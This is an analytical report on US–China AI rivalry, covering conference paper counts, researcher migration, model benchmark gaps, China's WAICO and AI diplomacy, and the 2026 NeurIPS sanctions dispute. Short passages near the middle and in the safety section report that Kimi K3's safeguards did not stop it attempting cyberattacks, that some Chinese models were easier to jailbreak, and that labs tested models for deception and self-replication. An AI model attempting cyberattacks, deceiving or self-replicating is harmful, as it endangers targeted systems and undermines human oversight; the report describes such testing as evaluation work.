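The United States leads in open-source AI software. Stanford HAI counted AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that at least ten users had marked with a star. In 2025, the United States had 31.7% of them, China 11.0% and India 5.2%. The count leaves out Chinese sites such as Gitee, which many Chinese programmers use instead, so China's true share is higher.

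### How the counting method changes the leader

AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences, so a country's share of papers at a selective conference is a better guide to quality than its share of all papers. The largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025, according to KrASIA.

The Economist counted NeurIPS papers by where the first author worked and found 2,152 for China and 1,810 for the United States. It was the first year China came out ahead. Another count, whose origin is hard to trace, has the United States ahead by about 2,450 papers to 2,370, and both counts could be right.

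A hypothetical conference has five papers, and every author works at a different institution. Three of the papers each have four authors in China, including the first author, and one in the United States. The other two papers each have two authors, all in the United States. The table shows which country leads under each of four methods, alongside a real result obtained with the same method or a similar one.

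| What counts | Five imaginary papers | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| The first author's workplace | China 3, US 2 | NeurIPS 2025: China 2,152, US 1,810 |
| Any author in the country | China 3, US 5 | NeurIPS 2025: China 2,370, US 2,450 (method inferred) |
| Every author separately | China 12, US 7 | NeurIPS 2025: China 12,046, US 9,058 |
| One point per paper, which the institutions share | China 2.4, US 2.6 | ICLR 2026: mainland China 28.1%, US 28.3% |

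The count that favours the United States seems to use the any-author method. Switching to that method from counting first authors would add about 640 papers to the American total and 220 to the Chinese total, as expected if Americans more often join papers led by others. These differences are approximate because The Economist's national figures add up to 5,763 and so seem to include papers outside the main programme. The figures of 12,046 and 9,058 come from Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, which seems to count every author of every paper, a method that gives more weight to countries with large research teams.

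The first author usually does most of the work on a machine-learning paper, so The Economist's method is probably the best guide to where the research happens. The any-author method is better for counting how many papers a country's researchers contributed to.

The last row of the table comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which met in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a viral chart that the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy made of the conference's papers. Among the 50 institutions with the most papers, mainland China had about 44% of the total and the United States 32%. Tsinghua University in Beijing had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford or MIT.

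The chart gave each institution full credit for every paper it contributed to. It also left out institutions below the top 50, which understates the output of a country whose research is spread across many smaller universities. When Lopushanskyy divided the credit for each paper among its institutions, China's lead disappeared.

These results also depend on whether China includes Hong Kong. Lopushanskyy's figures for mainland China exclude it, and adding even half a percentage point for Hong Kong to the divided-credit count would put China ahead. The Economist doesn't list Hong Kong separately and presumably included it in the Chinese total. In the ICLR chart, Hong Kong had 7.7% and the mainland 44%. If the ratio was similar at NeurIPS, the mainland alone had about 1,830 first-author papers, about 20 more than the United States.

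The two countries are therefore close to level at the leading conferences, and China's share is rising faster. In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) compared all the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor and that its contribution was growing faster than any other region's. No comparable count seems to have appeared yet for NeurIPS 2026.

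Even a large lead at a conference could overstate China's strength in AI research. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while much of America's best talent works in laboratories that publish little.

Other countries trail China by much more than the United States does on any of these counts. The Economist found 230 first-author papers from Britain, 76 from Japan and 28 from India. Kenya and South Africa, the only African countries on the list, had one each.

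### Where researchers train and work

MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, traced the education and employers of a sample of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022. The Economist did the same for 2025 with 600 papers and almost 4,000 authors. The earlier workplace figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

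| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly half | about half |
| Stayed in China, among those with a first degree from there | about a third | 58% | 68% |

China leads by a wide margin in training AI researchers. Nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities among the 2025 authors were Chinese, and Tsinghua alone accounted for 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for MIT. Only 12% took their first degree in the United States, down from 20% in 2019.

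China's lead by workplace is less certain. If authors of the same paper mostly work in the same country, the effective sample size is closer to 600 than 4,000, and a difference of five percentage points could be due to chance. But the full count of first authors also shows China ahead, so the lead may well be real.

The Economist also projected that by 2028 top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one. Repeating the change between 2022 and 2025 would give China 46% of them and the United States 22%, which is consistent with that ratio. But three surveys provide little data for a projection. "Top researcher" was also a narrower category in 2019, when NeurIPS accepted only about 1,400 papers.

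American institutions still depend heavily on people who trained in China. About 35% of the 2025 authors who worked in the United States had a first degree from a Chinese institution, as many as had one from an American institution. Of 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5, including managers and designers, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

Sheehan and Zhuang looked at whether researchers with first degrees from China are leaving American institutions. The 2019 sample of 675 researchers included 100 with such degrees who worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

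With a sample of 100, the true proportion who stayed could be from about 79% to 92%, but even 79% would rule out a mass return. The study doesn't measure how many younger researchers never came to America. The rising number who stay in China after their first degree suggests that the United States is losing ground among this younger group.

Counting people equally also hides how much one person can matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who returned, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company makes the Kimi models, which are among the strongest open-weight models in the world. Two of the ten founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

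Chinese companies may no longer need many such returnees. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the model that surprised American companies in January 2025, had a foreign degree. A Hoover Institution study that Fortune (2026) describes found that about a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had studied at American institutions. The findings probably differ because the study covered the researchers credited on five papers rather than the core team of one model. But it also found that nearly all of them had studied or trained in China.

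Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. This statistic is often cited in this debate, but it provides little information about Chinese researchers because the data come from a firm that tracks talent outside China.

### The best models

Companies now build nearly all the important models, so research papers are a poor guide to who has the best ones. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of *notable models*, which its staff select for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025.

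The AI Index has two versions of the national figures for that year. The PDF lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, while the web page, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), lists 59 and 35. The PDF uses Epoch's list as it stood on 12 February 2026, and Epoch keeps adding models from earlier years, so the web page probably has the current figures. Both versions have about five American models for every three Chinese ones. In the PDF, OpenAI had 19 models and Alibaba, the leading Chinese company, had 11. Neither version measures how good the models were.

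In Stanford HAI's best-known comparison of quality, an American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. CIW gives the scores as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, and 1,464 for the Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

The percentage gap is almost meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the models would be no different, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. The difference in points is more informative. Under the standard formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That lead is small, although people comparing everyday answers may not notice differences that matter in harder work.

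Researchers also measure the gap by how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single scale, found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five areas in April 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute examined the leading Chinese open-weight models. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made his own estimate of the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July.

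| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about 8 months |
| UK institute, via NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | at least 4 months, probably 6 |

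These estimates agree fairly well, considering that they rely on different tests. They imply a much larger gap than analysts cited in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) expected, who thought Kimi K3 would narrow it to weeks.

People can disagree so much about Kimi K3 because its performance relative to American models varies by test. It scored 1,679 in a test of how well models write the visible parts of websites, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. But it got only about 39% right on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics test, while some American models got close to 90%. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines several tests into an index, put it within three points of Fable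 5 at about a third of the cost per task.

Willison (2026) reported on 23 October that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had done better still, scoring 55 on the same index. This put the Chinese company ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and the best models from OpenAI and Google, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

American companies released stronger models in November, so the October ranking is already out of date and the gap has probably widened again. The gap on any one day depends heavily on who released a model last. The average delay over a year or two is more reliable, though it is slower to reflect a real change.

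The delay in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. Suppose the best models improve by one point a month and China is seven months, or seven points, behind. If progress doubles to two points a month and the delay falls to four months, the difference rises to eight points. Mowshowitz had something like this in mind when he wrote that the delay was shorter than before but that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months and eight points behind closed models in early 2026, though not all the open-weight models were Chinese.

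Mowshowitz also thought that Moonshot had partly *distilled* Kimi K3, that is, trained it on the answers of other companies' models. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, but it helps less with getting ahead, because another company has to build the better model first. If Chinese companies rely on it heavily, their short lag makes them look more able to lead than they are. How much they rely on it is disputed, and Chinese researchers' strong results at conferences suggest that they have plenty of ideas of their own.

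The United States invests more in AI than China, although the gap is smaller than private investment figures suggest. According to CIW, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out government investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. American companies also have better access to advanced chips, partly because of export controls.

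### Which kinds of leadership are established

China leads in the number of papers and patents and in training researchers, and no reasonable change of method would reverse any of these leads. It is roughly level with the United States at the main conferences. In 2024 the United States still led mainland China in the most-cited papers, but its margin had fallen from 31 papers to five in three years, and China was ahead if Hong Kong is included. The United States still has the best models.

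For future AI risks, how far American models lead matters more than the fact that they lead. Willison quotes an Anthropic test in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model took full control of a target program in 6% of attempts, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did so in 4%. Earlier models from both companies had never succeeded. When CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

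If Chinese developers reach a dangerous capability four to eight months after American ones, an agreement that binds only American companies will delay the spread of that capability by a few months at most. It could also shorten China's lag, since American companies that slowed down would be easier to catch up with.

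## How China shapes the international agenda on AI

An *agenda-setter* determines which questions others discuss and in which forum, whether or not it wins the argument. A country doesn't need the best models to do this. In 2023, Britain was well behind the United States and China in AI, but it got 28 governments to discuss loss of control over AI by hosting the Bletchley summit.

A government usually sets an agenda in four steps. It proposes a *frame*, a way of describing the problem that makes some solutions look natural. It gathers supporters for it and creates a forum where its own questions come first. Then it supplies money, training or technology to give other governments a reason to keep coming. China has taken all four steps since 2023. Its diplomats depart from the frame used at Bletchley by presenting unequal access to AI as a problem at least as serious as the danger of the technology.

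### From a frame to a UN resolution

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative gives development and security equal weight. In it, China opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, asks states that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty of recipient countries, and acknowledges that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee. China kept to this wording in 2025, when it submitted the text of the initiative as its *Contribution by China* (2025) to a UN commission that had asked for contributions on AI.

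On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 without a vote. The resolution was a Chinese proposal on *capacity building*, which means training, equipment and funding that help a country develop, test or regulate AI for itself. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. China and Zambia then formed a group at UN headquarters to promote capacity building, according to *China Plants The Flag*, a newsletter article from aicentral.

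This is probably China's clearest success as an agenda-setter, since even its main rival endorsed the text. But Cai and Guan (2026) point out in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that an earlier resolution, led by the United States in March 2024, had already linked AI governance to sustainable development and the digital divide. China got a separate resolution for one part of a widely shared agenda, and General Assembly resolutions don't oblige anyone to pay for the training.

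China moved from principles to proposals in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. The government also released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan on subjects including computing infrastructure, data, technical standards and safety. The World Internet Conference report describes the plan's measures as combining technical supervision, industrial promotion and international cooperation.

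*China’s Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that China's AI diplomacy, which used to focus on building infrastructure abroad and on the related technical standards, now aims to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance.

For almost a year after Li's speech, no country publicly said it would join. Then 29 countries signed on the same day, which suggests that Chinese diplomats had spent the year persuading governments one at a time.

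### What WAICO is for

Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement that founded WAICO article by article. Article 2 sets out four aims:

- to develop human-centred AI and make it available to all
- to expand cooperation and create a fair, non-discriminatory environment for AI development
- to narrow the gap between countries by widening access to AI technologies and services
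- to address the risks of AI together and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy systems

Risk is therefore on the list but does not dominate it. The functions in Article 3 are mostly practical. WAICO is meant to match members that need AI products with members that can supply them, help with capacity building, encourage open-source work and cooperate with other organisations. It is also meant to align members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI.

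None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a model. Article 3 also limits the organisation to civilian AI, so its remit excludes autonomous weapons, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's team counted among the gravest dangers.

### Who joined

SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards policy, lists 37 WAICO members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The table uses those names but counts Russia as European, so its number of Asian founders matches the 12 in the news reports. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows when the eight later members signed.

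| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
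| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

Kenya and South Africa signed up to China's AI alliance on the first day. India stayed out, as did Japan, the rest of the G7 and every EU country. The number of signatories had reached 38 by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

WAICO overlaps only partly with BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, although some commentators see it as a BRICS offshoot. Seven of the ten BRICS members (Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa) are among WAICO's 37 countries, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not. The other 30 WAICO countries are outside BRICS.

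A Chinese centre that SESEC cites estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's population. The total is closer to 40% based on the UN's figures for each country. China accounts for more than two-fifths of that total, and the other 36 countries together have less than a quarter of the world's people.

China also seems to be the only WAICO member that builds frontier models. WAICO as it stands can therefore add little to what China could promise by itself on coverage, meaning whether rules reach every capable developer.

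### How WAICO would take decisions

WAICO has two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions and elects a chairperson with regard to geographical balance, and the Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. Any state may apply to join, but the Council must approve the application. A member may leave with at least a year's notice.

The Council can meet if two-thirds of the members attend. It tries to reach consensus, and if that fails it can adopt a decision by two-thirds of the members present and voting.

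| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed if only that many attend and all vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras says 13 votes could carry a decision in a 29-member WAICO, but 13 is slightly less than two-thirds of 20. He also warns that one vote could carry a decision in a three-member WAICO. With two members at the meeting, that could happen only if one abstained.

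China has no veto under these rules, and 18 smaller countries could in principle outvote it. But China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has the most technology to offer. Governments that want training or equipment from Beijing have little reason to vote against it on a question that matters less to them.

Funding may influence WAICO more than voting does. The Council will set each member's annual contribution using the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and may consider the country's ability to pay. With the Council's approval, WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations, as long as the donations do not distort its aims. It can also earn revenue from joint projects. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund an organisation that aligns technical standards, although its rivals could offer money too.

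The agreement comes into force after three ratifications. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it in November 2026, making China the first country to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia has accepted it by government decree. The Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but the decree took effect that day, so the article may have confused the two. WAICO has a headquarters and 38 signatories, but without a third ratification the agreement would not be in force.

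Magliveras thinks the low threshold is a gamble. It lets WAICO start early, but if few others join, the organisation will have only a handful of members despite having "World" in its name. He also thinks WAICO might one day adopt binding rules on AI, which the UN shows no sign of doing. Its listed functions don't require this, and members as different as Brazil and Myanmar may find it hard to agree on any such rules.

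### Training places and other resources

The day after the signing, Xi promised that over five years China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and set up cooperation centres with regional groups, including the African Union, ASEAN and the Arab League. China would also help 30 countries use Mazu, a Chinese AI weather-warning system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

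Five thousand places over five years, spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, is seven or eight people a year from each. This is far too few to build a national AI industry. But it could make a large difference to a small regulator with no AI specialists, if the right people go and the course teaches them to examine models as well as use them.

The likely effect on the agenda is harder to measure. Officials who train in China will learn about Chinese systems and meet Chinese colleagues, and some may later write their country's rules. American and European scholarships work the same way. China would gain most where no other government offers comparable training.

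WAICO appears to have found such a gap. A June 2026 study described by aicentral compared it with 15 existing AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work. Kazakhstan's government gave similar reasons for joining, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. It wanted a place to exchange good practice, build its own capabilities and narrow the technological gap.

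### Influence through open-weight models

Chinese companies also spread their technology without any treaty. ChinaTechNews, using figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months and made over 300,000 modified versions. Google's Gemma had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's Llama 227 million.

Qwen's lead in downloads is so large that small differences in the counting periods hardly matter. But downloads don't measure how many people use a model, because automated systems may download the same model thousands of times, and someone can use ChatGPT every day without downloading anything.

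Adoption brings influence over *de facto* standards, the conventions that people follow because everyone else does. If thousands of companies build on Qwen, toolmakers will make sure their products work with it, and engineers will learn its quirks. Whoever trains the base model also decides which languages it handles well and which requests it refuses by default. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

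The influence China gains from this adoption may be limited. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot change that copy, switch it off or decide how people use it. The 300,000 modified versions suggest that many users want something different from what Alibaba released. Adoption also gives China no additional votes in the international bodies that write formal standards. Chinese developers sometimes follow American conventions too. DeepSeek and Moonshot made their programming interfaces compatible with OpenAI's because so much software already used that format.

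The commercial benefits are uncertain too. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that releasing model weights for free helps Chinese models spread but prevents their makers from charging much for them. If competition keeps profits close to zero, the companies may run short of money for the next model. Users would then have less reason to stay with Chinese technology.

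Companies in rich countries also use Chinese models, even though they have alternatives. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the American company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap.

The use of Chinese models abroad is only weak evidence of Chinese control. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers in California doesn't have to follow Chinese policy, and it can switch if a better model appears, although switching may cost a lot if the company has built many products around Qwen.

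For severe risks, the quality of a model's safeguards probably matters more than its developer's nationality. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. If such models become the default in many countries, their weaknesses will spread too. She thinks WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese and other models.

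### What China says and does about severe risks

Chinese officials pay attention to severe risks, even though they emphasize development abroad. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, although it remained tied to geopolitical competition and the desire for technological progress.

China's main official guidance on AI safety is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Chinese cybersecurity bodies published the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, under the direction of the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. It also covers the risk that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable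 it is.

Western readers would recognise most of these worries, but the framework is only guidance and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. China's binding rules on generative AI include 2023 measures on services for the public and a 2025 requirement to label AI-generated content. They deal mainly with what systems produce and show users, and much less with whether a model could escape human control.

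In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow line" thresholds, which serve as early warnings, and "red line" thresholds, beyond which the risk is intolerable.

The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line. Most passed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also passed those for biological and chemical risks. Those models are far weaker than today's, so the results are useful mainly as evidence that a major Chinese laboratory looks for the same dangers as Western ones do.

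The framework's effect on the companies with the strongest Chinese models is less clear. The Shanghai laboratory can't make Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot use its thresholds. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did sign voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the 16 that made promises in Seoul. As with the summit pledges, outsiders have trouble checking whether the companies keep these commitments. Kimi K3's safeguards failed in American and British tests, which suggests that good frameworks have not yet produced consistently safe releases.

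China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment judged in June 2025 that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. The British institute, by contrast, employs its own staff to test models before and after release.

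A network makes engagement easier in some ways, since a foreign researcher can reach several Chinese groups through it. But it is harder to know who speaks for the government and whether anyone in the network can require a company to fix a fault.

Chinese scientific groups have issued their own AI governance initiative, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*. Cui Yong of Tsinghua University said that AI agents raised questions about who is responsible for their decisions, how to stop criminals from using them for fraud, and how to prevent data leaks across borders. Most of these problems extend existing harms, and officials in Kenya or India might want to work on them before turning to loss of control over AI.

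### The APEC summit in Shenzhen

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is a better test of Chinese influence than WAICO, because it includes the United States and Japan, whereas governments that dislike China's agenda can stay out of WAICO. Only six of APEC's 21 member economies are on the list of 37 WAICO signatories. APEC's leaders decide by consensus. China chaired the forum in 2026 and hosted the leaders in Shenzhen in November.

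Xi had promoted the plan for WAICO a year earlier, at the APEC summit in South Korea. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, observers expected AI regulation and free trade to be the two main subjects that China would push in Shenzhen.

The leaders issued a 23-point "Shenzhen Vision" that contained little on AI governance. They praised APEC's efforts to advance discussions, such as its AI initiative, and recognised risks that are already common, such as data leaks and online scams. South Korea, not China, had proposed the initiative, which APEC leaders approved for 2026–2030, according to MLex's *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative*.

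One APEC text supports only limited conclusions. APEC makes no binding decisions, and its members have struggled to agree on other subjects too, issuing no joint statement in 2018. ABC Color describes AI regulation as a point of contention between China and the United States, so American resistance likely explains the weak wording, although the published text doesn't show who objected to what. The two countries had also announced their own AI dialogue in September, and China may have preferred to keep the harder questions for that.

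Still, the summit is evidence against the stronger versions of the claim that China sets the world's AI agenda. China chaired and hosted it and had a year to prepare, but could not get the United States to endorse anything substantial. In 2024 the United States had co-sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity building. That resolution may have been easier to support because it required almost nothing of the United States, while a text on governance in 2026 could have looked like an endorsement of a Chinese-led system.

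China's agenda-setting power seems to depend on the forum and the subject. It can put development and access near the top of the agenda where most participants are developing countries, and it can build new forums for those who agree with it. China has much less control where the United States has to consent.

### Service to developing countries, or a bid for influence?

At WAICO's launch, Xi called it a major move to respond to developing countries' wishes and unite the international community, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and that every nation needed a seat at the table.

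Recent American policy has made this case more persuasive. The Indian Express' *In China's creation of new global AI body* describes a growing concern that safety could become a pretext for denying technology to other countries. Its example is a US government directive in June 2026 to suspend access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all non-US nationals. A government that relied on those models would have learned that Washington could cut off its access, a risk that Chinese open weights don't carry.

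Critics see WAICO as a rival centre of power. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that China wants to make its own approach normal. He thinks WAICO could succeed without replacing existing bodies, because members that get used to treating control of information as a matter for each state can promote that view in more influential forums. He is especially worried about Beijing's idea of "sovereignty", which he says leaves little room for human rights law.

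There is evidence both that WAICO supports the UN and that it competes with it. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to convergence with the UN's work, but China created it as a separate organisation in Shanghai a few months after the General Assembly had appointed the UN Panel. If China's only aim had been to strengthen the UN, it could have put the same money and training into UN programmes. But the G7, the OECD and the summit hosts also built their own forums, and few Western governments regarded those as attacks on the UN.

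In Blablová's less dramatic reading, WAICO so far mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries, and it may give China a regular group of supporters for its positions at the UN. This fits the evidence well, because the training places, the cooperation centres and the weather system could all have gone ahead without a treaty.

Washington has considered a response to the competition. ChinaTechNews reports that the State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity against "duplicative initiatives". The draft did not name China or WAICO, and officials had not sent it by mid-August. If Washington did force countries to choose, Kenya would be in an awkward position because it belongs to WAICO and also tests models with Western institutes.

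Most foreign aid is meant partly to help developing countries and partly to gain influence over them. For a country that accepts China's help, the practical question is how easily it could later refuse further help. Cai and Guan, although they write from a Chinese university, recommend that cooperation agreements with outside partners include clauses against lock-in. They also argue that formal representation in international talks matters less than being able to evaluate models, regulate what the government buys, build datasets and get computing power. A country that gained those abilities from WAICO could use them to test Chinese models as strictly as American ones.

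## Sanctions, security rules and mistrust between research communities

Rivalry between the United States and China also affects researchers who take no part in diplomacy. In March 2026, a link in a conference handbook led Chinese scientific societies to call for a boycott of NeurIPS, where China had become the largest contributor of papers a few months earlier.

### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

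The foundation that runs NeurIPS is in California and must follow American sanctions law. The strictest sanctions apply to *Specially Designated Nationals* (SDNs), people and organisations with whom Americans may do almost no business. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the SDN list, which includes 873 Chinese entities according to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

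OFAC has other lists with much narrower effects. One names Chinese companies with alleged military links, including Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. Americans may not buy shares in these companies, but the list doesn't stop anyone from reviewing their papers.

On Monday 23 March the organisers released their handbook for authors, which excluded submissions from SDNs and from anyone who represented or was affiliated with one. The handbook also linked to an OFAC search tool that covers a broader set of restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains. A researcher who looked up Huawei there would have found it and reasonably assumed that its staff could not submit. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters described the policy as an expansion of the earlier restrictions.

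On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange. It asked Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference or reviewing for it, and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. Many Chinese universities consult that list when they judge a researcher's work, so removal could have hurt NeurIPS for years.

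The call to stop reviewing was also a serious threat. NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,921 technical reviewers that year. If Chinese institutions supplied reviewers in proportion to their 37% share of authors, a complete boycott would have removed about 8,100 of them. Chinese companies also help fund the conference. Huawei had previously been a sponsor, and ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor in 2025, according to KrASIA.

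Two more Chinese societies protested on Thursday 26 March. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott and said it would drop NeurIPS from its own recommended list, while the China Society of Image and Graphics objected to what it saw as discrimination. Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not referee papers for the conference, although she had no link to a listed institution or a sanctioned country.

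At least six scholars publicly declined invitations to be NeurIPS area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026). NeurIPS had 1,985 area chairs in 2025, so it could easily have replaced six.

On Friday 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, withdrew its support. CAST is affiliated with the government, which gave its decision more political weight than the CCF's. NeurIPS reversed its policy soon afterwards. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond what the law required.

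The organisers changed the link and clarified the text. Under the current rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, they refuse papers from SDNs and their representatives or affiliates but consider papers from institutions on the other lists. The corrected page wrongly places OFAC in the State Department. The lists are easy to confuse. For example, an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly calls Huawei, SenseTime and several other companies SDNs.

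The correction restored access for the best-known Chinese AI companies but kept the ban on 873 entities. It is debatable whether American law requires such a ban in academic publishing. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers by authors in embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. That reversal concerned countries rather than SDNs, so it may not help NeurIPS. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

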